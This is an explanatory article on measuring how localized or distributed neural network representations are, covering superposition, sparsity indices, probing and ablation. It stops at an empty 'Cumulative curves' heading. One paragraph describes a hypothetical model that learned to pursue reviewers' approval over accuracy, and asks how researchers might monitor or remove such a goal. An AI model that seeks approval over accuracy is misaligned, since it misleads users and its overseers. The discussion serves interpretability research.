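# Measuring how localized or distributed a neural representation is

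## What it means for a representation to be localized or distributed

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. When some of the numbers inside the network vary reliably with a fact about the input, such as the language of a sentence, researchers say that the network represents that fact. A representation is localized when a small, identifiable part of the network carries it, and distributed when many parts carry it jointly. These parts can be neurons, dimensions, places in the network or weights, and a representation can be localized by one of these measures and distributed by another.

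### The parts of a network

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one output coordinate of a layer's multiply-and-add step. In a layer with four neurons, for example, an input sentence might produce the values (4, 0, 1, 1). This list is the layer's activation for that input, and it is a point in a four-dimensional space.

A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The activation's value along a direction is the sum of each neuron's value times its weight, which here is 3. A single neuron is also a direction. The first neuron is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the activation's value along it is 4. One or more directions span a subspace. For example, the first two neurons span a plane. A basis is a full set of axes for writing the activation. The neurons form one basis. Another is (1/2,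 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2), (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2) and (1/2, −1/2, −1/2, 1/2), in which the same activation is (3, 1, 2, 2).

Most large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Each layer's attention heads move information from one token position to another, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Most researchers use "neurons" in a language model to mean the hidden units of the MLP. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). A site is any place in the model where someone measures or intervenes, such as one layer at one token position.

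### Grandmother cells and distributed codes

Neuroscientists were debating localized codes long before language models existed. They use the term "grandmother cell" for a neuron that responds to one specific, complex thing. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the term to a humorous story that Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969, in which a surgeon removes the brain cells that encode a patient's mother and then moves on to studying "grandmother cells".

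*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts local and distributed representations in artificial networks. A local representation gives each entity its own computing element. In a distributed one, a pattern over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps represent many entities. Distributed representations have greater capacity, since four neurons that are either on or off can represent only four things if each gets its own neuron, but can form sixteen patterns. They also help the network generalize. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, adjusting the weights to store the fact that chimpanzees like onions automatically raises the network's estimate that gorillas like them. The drawback is that two patterns over the same neurons interfere with each other, so it is hard to represent a chimpanzee and an onion at once. Hinton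 and colleagues addressed this by giving the eater and the eaten separate modules, each with its own distributed code.

Both sides later cited recordings from the human brain. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe "concept cells" in epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. The best-known cell looks like a grandmother cell, since it responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other people, animals and landmarks. But some such cells also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star, and the estimates that Rey and colleagues report are far from one cell per concept. Up to a million of the region's roughly billion neurons respond to each concept, and each neuron responds to 50 to 150 people or objects. These are upper bounds, partly because a session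 with about 100 pictures cannot detect a cell that responds to fewer than one picture in a hundred. Barwich takes the recordings as evidence for sparse coding, in which a small group of neurons represents each item and the groups overlap. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, maintains that the brain uses grandmother cells widely, and he defended this view again in a 2020 commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*.

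Some of this disagreement is about what "distributed" means. *Distributed Representation* (1989), a University of Pittsburgh thesis, observed that nobody had given a general and systematic account of distribution. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reports the philosopher Tim van Gelder's later finding that researchers used the term in different ways, one common sense being that many units represent each item. That sense is too loose, because it would include a thousand neurons that all fire for grandmother and for nothing else, which is a grandmother code with spare copies. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* gives a definition that excludes this case. It calls a system local if its cells fall into groups of one or more, each corresponding to one distinct property, and distributed if the patterns for different properties overlap and only the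 activity of several cells together determines which property is present. Classifying a code therefore requires knowing both how many neurons represent an item and what else those neurons represent.

### Four things to count

Suppose the four-neuron layer represents how formal a text is, as a number s. In one network the layer writes s along (1, 0, 0, 0), so a text with s = 2 produces the activation (2, 0, 0, 0). In a second network the layer writes s along (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), and the same text produces (1, 1, 1, 1). Later layers can recover s equally well in both networks by taking a weighted sum of the four activations, with the entries of the direction as weights, which gives 2. The first network uses one neuron and the second uses four, but both use one dimension, because the activation moves along a line as s varies.

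Silencing neuron 1 in the first network wipes out s, and silencing any other neuron has no effect. In the second network, silencing any one neuron leaves three quarters of the value, because (1, 1, 1, 0) gives 1.5 along the direction instead of 2. Someone who tested the neurons one by one would find a single crucial neuron in the first network and four mildly useful ones in the second. The second network doesn't hold anything more complicated, although this test might suggest it does. In the alternative basis given earlier, (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (2, 0, 0, 0).

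Some variables need more than one dimension. The hour of the day fits naturally on a circle, which takes two coordinates, because a line would put 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. at opposite ends. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite recent work finding that some features in trained networks have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Two dimensions can again lie on two neurons or spread over all four.

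Counting neurons makes little sense at some sites. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) distinguishes sites that have a privileged basis from sites that don't. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special and encourages features to align with them during training. The residual stream has no such axes. One could apply any invertible linear map to its coordinates, undo the map in the weights that read from the stream, and get a model that behaves identically. The map can change how many coordinates a feature occupies, so that count means very little, but it preserves the number of dimensions the feature occupies.

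The number of sites that hold a representation should be counted separately from the number of neurons used at each site. A network might hold s on one neuron in layer 5 at the final token and nowhere else, or it might hold one-neuron copies at every token position from layer 5 onward. The neuron count per site is the same in both cases, but the number of sites differs. Hinton and colleagues drew a similar distinction to reconcile distributed codes with the evidence that brain functions have locations. They described representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", meaning that different modules handle different kinds of content, and the patterns within each module are distributed.

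Weights can also be localized or distributed. An activation lasts only while the network processes one input, so whatever the network retains between inputs is in its weights. Hinton and colleagues point out that each connection strength helps to store many patterns, so no particular memory has an identifiable location. This holds even when the activation is as local as possible, because a single neuron's value may depend on thousands of incoming weights, none of them important alone. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a further complication in transformers. Features influence one another through the residual stream, which is too narrow to keep them all apart, so the effective weights between features overlap as well. Two features that never occur together can therefore have a large effective weight between them that appears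 to be part of the mechanism but isn't.

### Features as directions, and superposition

"Feature" is a loose term for a property of the input that a network represents. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without settling on one. Their working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation breaks down into features that can be understood independently, each with its own direction. If features with directions W₁, W₂ and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. The vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", lands close to the vector for "queen". Giving each feature its own direction would also be convenient, because a neuron in the next layer takes a weighted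 sum of its inputs and can therefore pick out such a feature in one step. The feature may still be a very complicated function of the input.

Four neurons have room for only four mutually perpendicular directions. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it is possible if the directions overlap a little. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with three colours in two dimensions, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), evenly spaced around a circle. Pure red, read along the green direction, gives −1/2 instead of 0. This error is called interference, and a nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes it. The point identifies the colour uniquely as long as at most two of the three colours are present. When all three are present at full strength, their vectors cancel, so white lands on the same point as black.

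Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions, and varied how sparse the features were. When all the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network fitted in four as two opposing pairs, and at 90% it fitted in all five as a pentagon. The number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces can hold many more features. Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

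If it does carry over, a typical feature is one-dimensional but spread across many neurons, and a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Much of the field drew that conclusion and switched from studying neurons to using sparse autoencoders, second networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary.

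In 2026 several groups argued that this was premature. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. In October Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles" and estimated that roughly 90% of those in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, though the figure depends on what counts as one function. The following month Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes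 the word "John" (the tool is John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still distributed, in that making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons were generally related to the fact.

Whether a model seems to need few neurons depends on whether one counts them as a share of the total or as an absolute number. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in error in 23 models of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the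 share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That increase makes the largest model harder to interpret neuron by neuron, despite the smaller share.

### Present or used

A network can represent a property without using it. Suppose again that a layer writes s along (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), and that the only neuron reading from that layer has the weights (1, −1, 0, 0). The contributions of the first two neurons cancel, so s never reaches the output. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations, would still recover s perfectly, so its success shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes, for instance with an interchange intervention,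 which swaps in the values from another input.

Research on superposition has a likely example of this confusion. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, so the dog neurons contained information about the car, but nothing in the network used it as a car feature.

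The distinction matters most for a learned objective, a goal that a network acquires in training and that guides its choices. This goal may differ from the one the network was trained on. For example, a model that earned its rewards by pleasing reviewers might pursue approval when its developers wanted accuracy. To identify such a goal, researchers have to know what to look for, such as a neuron, a direction or a pattern across layers. Monitoring it is easy if a few numbers at one site track it on every input, and much harder if it has no fixed site. Removing it is hardest, because deleting one copy achieves little if others remain or if the weights can rebuild it. Shone and Dunlap studied a simpler removal problem, testing methods for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it from the network.

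## Indices of sparsity and concentration

A concentration index is a single number that measures how unevenly units share a total, such as their combined contribution to one of a network's outputs. Suppose a researcher estimates the contributions of four neurons, for instance by silencing each in turn, and gets 4, 2, 1 and 1. The first neuron contributes the most, but only as much as the other three combined. Signal-processing researchers call this unevenness sparsity and have dozens of measures for it. These measures can disagree about which of two sets of contributions is more concentrated, so a claim that a representation is localized is hard to interpret without knowing which index was used.

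### The main indices

The N contributions have absolute values c₁, …, c_N, which sum to Σc. The share of unit i is pᵢ = cᵢ/Σc, so the shares in the example are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

The simplest index is the number of units whose contribution exceeds a threshold. The example has two such units at a threshold of 1.5 and four at a threshold of 0.5.

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give it in a form that sorts the contributions from smallest to largest, with c₍ₖ₎ as the k-th smallest:

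Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎/Σc) × (N − k + ½)/N

The Gini index is 0 when all N units contribute equally and 1 − 1/N when one unit contributes everything. For four units with sorted shares of 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, the weights are 7/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The weighted sum is 0.344, so the Gini index is 1 − 2 × 0.344 = 0.31.

The Hoyer measure uses the ratio of the sum of the contributions to their Euclidean length, √Σc². That ratio is √N when all units are equal and 1 when one unit has everything, and the formula rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

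Hoyer = (√N − Σc/√Σc²) / (√N − 1)

Here the ratio is 8/√22, or 1.71, which gives 0.29.

Normalized entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N, runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for a single active unit to 1 for equal shares. It is 0.88 for the example.

The effective number of units is 1/Σpᵢ², which equals k when k units share the total equally and the rest contribute nothing. Physicists call Σpᵢ² the inverse participation ratio. Many researchers replace pᵢ with shares of the squared contributions, qᵢ = cᵢ²/Σc². In the example, this raises the first neuron's share from 50% to 73% and lowers the effective number of units from 2.9 to 1.8.

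Neuroscientists use the Treves–Rolls measure, (Σc/N)² / (Σc²/N), usually on firing rates. It is the effective number, computed on absolute shares, divided by N. Low values mean a sparse code, and the example scores 0.73. Neuroscientists apply the measure to many neurons' responses to one stimulus to see how many neurons represent an item, and to one neuron's responses to many stimuli to see how selective that neuron is.

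The table shows how each index responds when the list gains four inactive units, and when it gains a copy of every unit.

| Index | (4, 2, 1, 1) | Four zeros added | Every unit duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count above 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gini | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Hoyer | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Normalized entropy | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Effective number, absolute shares | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
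| Effective number, squared shares | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Treves–Rolls | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

### What each choice commits the user to

Four inactive neurons don't change what the network computes, but including them doubles the population and lowers the fraction of neurons that are active, so the Gini index more than doubles. Gini, Hoyer, normalized entropy and Treves–Rolls all depend on which neurons are counted, so anyone who reports one of them has to justify the choice of population.

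The choice can matter a lot in practice. Tigges and colleagues switched off 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, but none in one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, it found that the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same increase in error.

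Comparisons between bases have the same problem. Arora and colleagues compared MLP neurons with sparse autoencoders that had eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions. Most of those features are inactive on any given input, so the autoencoder would have a higher Gini index because of its width alone. They avoided this by comparing the number of units needed in each basis.

The effective number has the opposite limitation, because it ignores population size. Fifty effective neurons out of 100 get the same score as fifty out of 10,000. The measure is therefore useful for deciding how many neurons to monitor, but not for judging whether a layer is selective. It also requires a choice between absolute and squared shares. Absolute shares suit contributions that add up to an effect, while squared shares suit activations, whose squares add up to the squared length of the vector.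 However, squaring lets the largest units dominate the score.

All of these indices ignore signs, so two neurons that contribute 5 and −5 score the same as two that contribute 5 each, even though the first pair cancels out.

Averaging contributions over inputs before computing the index can also change the result. Suppose a network uses a different single neuron for each of four inputs. The effective number is 1 for each input, but 4 if the contributions are averaged first. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the computation on a single input and the second describes all four inputs together.

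### Six criteria for a sparsity measure

To choose between measures, Hurley and Rickard tested whether fifteen of them respond to simple changes as a good measure should. They took four criteria from research on wealth inequality and two from earlier work on sparsity.

| Criterion | Change to the list | Sparsity should |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | A larger unit gives some of its value to a smaller one, without the two trading places | fall |
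| Scaling | Every value is multiplied by the same positive number | stay the same |
| Rising Tide | Every value grows by the same amount | fall |
| Cloning | The list gains a copy of every unit | stay the same |
| Bill Gates | One unit that is already large enough grows further | rise |
| Babies | The list gains a unit with value zero | rise |

Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index met all six criteria. The Hoyer measure and normalized entropy each failed only the cloning criterion. Threshold counts did badly. For example, a Robin Hood transfer that turns (0, 1, 3, 5) into (0, 2, 3, 4) spreads activity more evenly, but the number of nonzero units stays at three.

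The effective number on absolute shares is the inverse square of a measure that Hurley and Rickard call ℓ²/ℓ¹, the Euclidean length divided by the sum. They list ℓ²/ℓ¹ as failing Rising Tide, cloning and Babies, but the Rising Tide result is an algebra error. Adding 0.5 to each value in their own test case, (1, 3, 5), lowers the measure from 0.657 to 0.637, as Rising Tide requires, and adding a positive constant to every value always lowers it unless the values are all equal. The measure does fail cloning and Babies, but a count of active neurons should fail both, because copying every neuron should double the count and adding an idle neuron shouldn't change it.

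The effective number computed on squared shares also fails the Robin Hood criterion. Moving 0.01 from the second unit to the first turns (0.3, 1, 2) into (0.31, 0.99, 2), which is slightly more equal, but the effective number drops from 1.523 to 1.518, indicating more concentration. It drops because the transfer lowers the sum of the squares, which raises the largest unit's share of that sum.

Hurley and Rickard call cloning, the requirement that duplicating the list leave the index unchanged, "somewhat controversial" and concede that it is arguable for some applications. The statistical argument for it is that if the contributions are samples from some distribution, drawing more of them should bring the index closer to a stable value, and an index that changes whenever the list doubles may never settle. The requirement makes sense for comparing a small layer with a large one, but less sense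 for removing a representation, because removing eight neurons takes more work than removing four.

The Gini index passes or fails the cloning criterion depending on how it is normalized. Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues (2015), in *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy*, use a version that gives 0.25 for the example and 0.28 for the duplicated list, and they classify both Gini and Hoyer as failing. They also describe a family of measures called pq-means that passes. One member is minus the square root of the Treves–Rolls measure, so Treves–Rolls meets all six of Hurley and Rickard's criteria once its sign is reversed. Hurley and Rickard did not include it among the fifteen measures they tested. The criteria help rule out bad measures of relative concentration, but they don't single out the Gini index, and they don't help a researcher decide whether to measure a share or a count.

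### A few very large values

Different indices can give conflicting results for the same layer. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have an activation of 1 and one more has an activation of 100. The effective number of neurons is 1.2 when computed from shares of squared activation, which suggests a one-neuron code, but 110 when computed from shares of absolute activation. The Gini index of the absolute activations is 0.09, which suggests that the neurons are almost equally active.

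Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, cites earlier work showing that language models have "massive activations", a handful of values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and largely independent of the input. These values can make every input look equally concentrated. Brzezinka compared how four Polish language models spread their activity when a question named a famous person or place and when it named an invented one. Before computing the effective number and the entropy on squared shares, Brzezinka clipped each layer's activations at the 99th percentile, replacing anything larger with the value at that percentile.

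For athletes, the better of the two indices separated famous from invented names with a score between 0.946 and 0.984, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score doesn't depend on which group has the higher index values. The indices also separated famous athletes from real but obscure ones, so the result isn't just a reaction to made-up names. However, neither index reliably predicted whether the model's answers about famous athletes were correct.

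Brzezinka tried four clipping settings on the smallest model and found that the choice mattered. When the best layer was chosen separately for each setting, the entropy score stayed between 0.89 and 0.94, so some signal remains under any reasonable setting. But at the layer used for the main result, the score was about 0.94 with clipping at the 99th percentile, 0.51 at the 95th and 0.73 with no clipping. A claim about a particular layer could therefore depend on the clipping level.

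Clipping also sets a minimum on the effective number of neurons. If a layer has 10,000 neurons and a researcher clips their magnitudes at the 99th percentile, about 100 of them will be tied for largest. The effective number then can't fall below about 100, even if a single neuron carried the representation. Clipping is reasonable for massive activations that carry no information about the input, but it is a poor default when a representation might be localized to one neuron.

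### Rotating the basis

Every index so far depends on the basis in which the activation is written. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) from the formality example has an effective number of 4 and a Gini index of 0. In the alternative basis, the same activation is (2, 0, 0, 0), which has an effective number of 1 and a Gini index of 0.75.

Any index of how many neurons are active has to depend on the neuron axes. A rotation can carry any activation vector to any other of the same length, so an index that never changed under rotation would give all vectors of equal length the same score. It couldn't distinguish (1, 1, 1, 1) from (2, 0, 0, 0). Some vectors do keep the same coordinates under particular rotations. For example, (4, 2, 1, 1) has the same coordinates in both of these bases.

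Effective rank avoids the problem by counting dimensions. It takes activations from many inputs and arranges them in a matrix with one row per input. The matrix has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the activations extend along a set of perpendicular directions. These directions depend on the activations themselves, so rotating the basis leaves the singular values unchanged. With sᵢ = σᵢ/Σσ, the formula is:

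Effective rank = exp(−Σ sᵢ log sᵢ)

If only formality varies, the effective rank is 1, whether the layer stores it on one neuron or four. If a layer places the hours of the day evenly around a circle centred on zero, the effective rank is 2.

Effective rank can change under changes of basis other than rotation. Stretching one axis of that circle by a factor of ten lowers the effective rank from 2 to about 1.4, although the representation still needs two dimensions. In the residual stream, other weights can compensate for any such stretch, so effective rank can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Effective rank also counts all the variation in the matrix, so researchers must isolate a variable before measuring its dimension. In Brzezinka's study, effective rank was an unreliable signal of familiarity, with scores from 0.67 to 0.94 across the four models.

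### Whether neurons are worth counting

Dependence on the basis does little harm when there is good reason to prefer one basis. In theory, an MLP's neurons form such a privileged basis, and Arora and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that required a singular or plural verb, then looked for the smallest set of units that preserved the model's preference for the right form when every other unit was fixed at its average value. Sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates of the MLP's output. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, so nearly the same information looked about 100 times more distributed in the output coordinates. With a better method of estimating contributions, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough for near-perfect results.

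A small set of neurons is easier to interpret if each neuron does one thing, but evidence in 2023 suggested that most don't. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that a project at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

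Cammarata estimates that 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Models and tools have improved since 2023, but the jump from 1.7% to 90% must also be partly due to what counts as "one job". Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy" and then came to detect "do it yourself", and treats this as a single job that branched out. Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call them unrelated.

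An experiment on image models is harder to explain by a change of standard. The last layer of InceptionV1, the network in which researchers first described many of these mixed neurons, had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix unrelated features, the mixing should have persisted. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the greater mixing of unrelated features that superposition would predict.

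Shone and Dunlap found that neurons in language models rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, a result that depends less on how one groups inputs. A neuron always adds the same vector, varying only in size and sign, so a neuron shared by two unrelated features would tend to add something for both each time. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which makes counts from different layers easier to compare.

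Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons could predict what the neurons do. A judge model given a neuron's description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy task. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. They still found some polysemantic neurons. Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the architecture. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the model had already routed the tokens to different experts. It hasn't yet run that check on the model Tigges and colleagues studied, and it plans a separate test of the 90% figure.

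The main argument for superposition is that language models seem to know far more facts than they have neurons. But a fact doesn't need its own neuron or direction if the model can recall it through a combination of neurons with more general meanings. Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts involve many related neurons fits this explanation. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) proposes that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. This prediction applies to networks near full capacity and rests partly on toy models.

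The late-2026 evidence favours Linsefors's division, which is to count neurons in the MLP layers and dimensions in the residual stream. Most MLP neurons seem to have a main function that people can describe. Representations can still be distributed, because a model can use hundreds of thousands of readable neurons on a single token. Individual neurons can also be worse detectors than combinations of neurons. When Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, they did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The labels may explain some of that gap, but part of it could be due to information that no single neuron carries.

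## Measuring how much each unit contributes

A concentration index is calculated from a list of each unit's contribution, which researchers measure in three main ways. They can measure how well each unit predicts a property of the input, how much the output changes when they remove the unit, or how much the unit adds on average to different combinations of the others. These methods can give very different results. For example, a unit that predicts a property perfectly may have no effect on the output, and removing a unit that the network relies on may leave the output unchanged.

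### Sparse probing

A sparse probe is a classifier that predicts a property from the activations of at most k neurons. The researcher supplies one layer's activations on many texts, with a label for each text, and gets a set of k neurons and an accuracy. Repeating this for different values of k gives a curve of accuracy against k. If accuracy is high at k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the property. If accuracy keeps rising up to k = 50, the probe benefits from combining many neurons.

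In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, lowering k, the number of neurons a probe could use, from 256 to 1. Testing every set of neurons would have taken far too long, so at each step they kept the neurons with the largest weights and retrained the probe. In one early layer, three neurons each fired for "social security" and for many unrelated phrases, but their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from other text. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, though many features didn't follow the trend. These results supported the view that many neurons mix unrelated features, but the 2026 work on MLP neurons has since weakened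 that view.

A rising curve has more than one explanation. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe for athletes may need several neurons because the layer has a separate neuron for each sport, not because several neurons jointly encode "athlete". A curve can also make a distributed representation look localized. The network from earlier writes a text's formality, s, along (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), so each neuron's value is s/2 and a probe can recover s from any one of them. Accuracy is perfect at k = 1, although the network spreads s over four neurons. In general, a search for the smallest sufficient set of neurons leaves out redundant ones. Each probe also uses only one layer, so it misses features that a model builds up over several layers.

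### Decodable but unused

A probe can recover information that the network doesn't use, as the earlier example with cancelling weights showed. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained linear probes on language models' activations to predict whether each model would answer a reasoning problem correctly. They then subtracted each activation's component along the directions that the probes relied on. This changed only 1.5% of the models' predictions.

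That figure is weak evidence on its own because it comes from a test on only five problems, the ones that all 14 models in the main group had solved. On the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of predictions changed. Usama and Chang's probes were also right only 66% of the time on models they hadn't been trained on, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the directions may have held little information about correctness.

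Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, looked for a direction in Llama-2-7B that represents the year a named person was born. To test a direction, they took a prompt about one person and replaced the activation's value along that direction with the value from a prompt about someone else. If the model uses the direction, its guess should move to the decade when the second person was born. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear probe, gave the direction with the lowest prediction error. But swapping values along it worked no better than leaving the activation unchanged, with a squared error of 13.7 in both cases. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, predicted birth years less accurately but cut the error after swapping to 7.1. Training a direction specifically to make the swaps work cut it to 6.4.

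The explanation is in the formula for the probe's weights. Write the activations along perpendicular directions whose values are uncorrelated with one another. The probe's weight on each direction is then

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the direction's value and the birth year, σ² is the variance of that value, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero for ordinary least squares. Suppose the network uses a direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, so its weight is 0.5. An unused direction that hardly varies might have a variance of 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.001. Its weight is 10, so it dominates the probe. With λ/n set to 0.1, the two weights become 0.45 and 0.01.

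Some of the least-squares probe's low error came from overfitting, because Emneby and colleagues fitted 4,096 weights to 8,000 prompts and measured the error on the same prompts. But they saw the same pattern in a small transformer for which they could list every input of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise to fit. They recommend ridge regression with λ chosen by its effect on swaps, so a good probe still requires an intervention.

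The units with the largest weights in a probe may not be the ones that most affect behaviour, even when the probe's direction as a whole does affect it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied such a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13–27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

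A unit can also affect the output when a probe can barely decode the relevant information from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, changing the middle-layer tokens on the objects affected the count, although a probe could barely read the count from any of them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from those tokens, but changing them had no effect. One plausible reason is that each middle-layer token holds only a local piece of the information, which attention later combines. Decodability can also exaggerate how many layers matter. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in the model Chameleon-7B, a probe was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

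### Removing units one at a time

Ablation directly tests whether a model uses a unit. The researcher chooses a numerical measure of the model's behaviour, replaces the unit's activation with a fixed or unrelated value, and records how much the measure changes. When Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron to zero in their smallest model, its prediction error on French text rose by 8%. Doing the same in the largest model raised the error by only 0.2%. The larger model may rely less on its French neuron, or other neurons may compensate when it is removed. Ablating one neuron at a time can't distinguish these explanations.

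The result also depends on the replacement value. Common choices are zero, the unit's average, and its value on a randomly chosen input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all three on one scale, using pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. A dose of +1 leaves the unit at its own value, −1 gives it the value from the other statement, and 0 puts it halfway between, where it no longer indicates which statement the model is reading.

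Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 2, the midpoint, removes the signal. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which overshoots the value for "false" and sends a strong signal in the wrong direction. If the neuron's average is 2, ablating to the average works for this pair. But for a pair with the values 2.3 and 2.1, setting the neuron to 2 is also a dose of −2. Standard ablations therefore apply a dose that varies from pair to pair and that the researcher doesn't control.

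Ahmad and colleagues fixed the dose at −1 and found that contributions were very concentrated in four language models that judged whether factual statements were true. Changing one neuron in Llama-3-8B, or two in each of the other three models, reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53–57%.

### Cumulative curves

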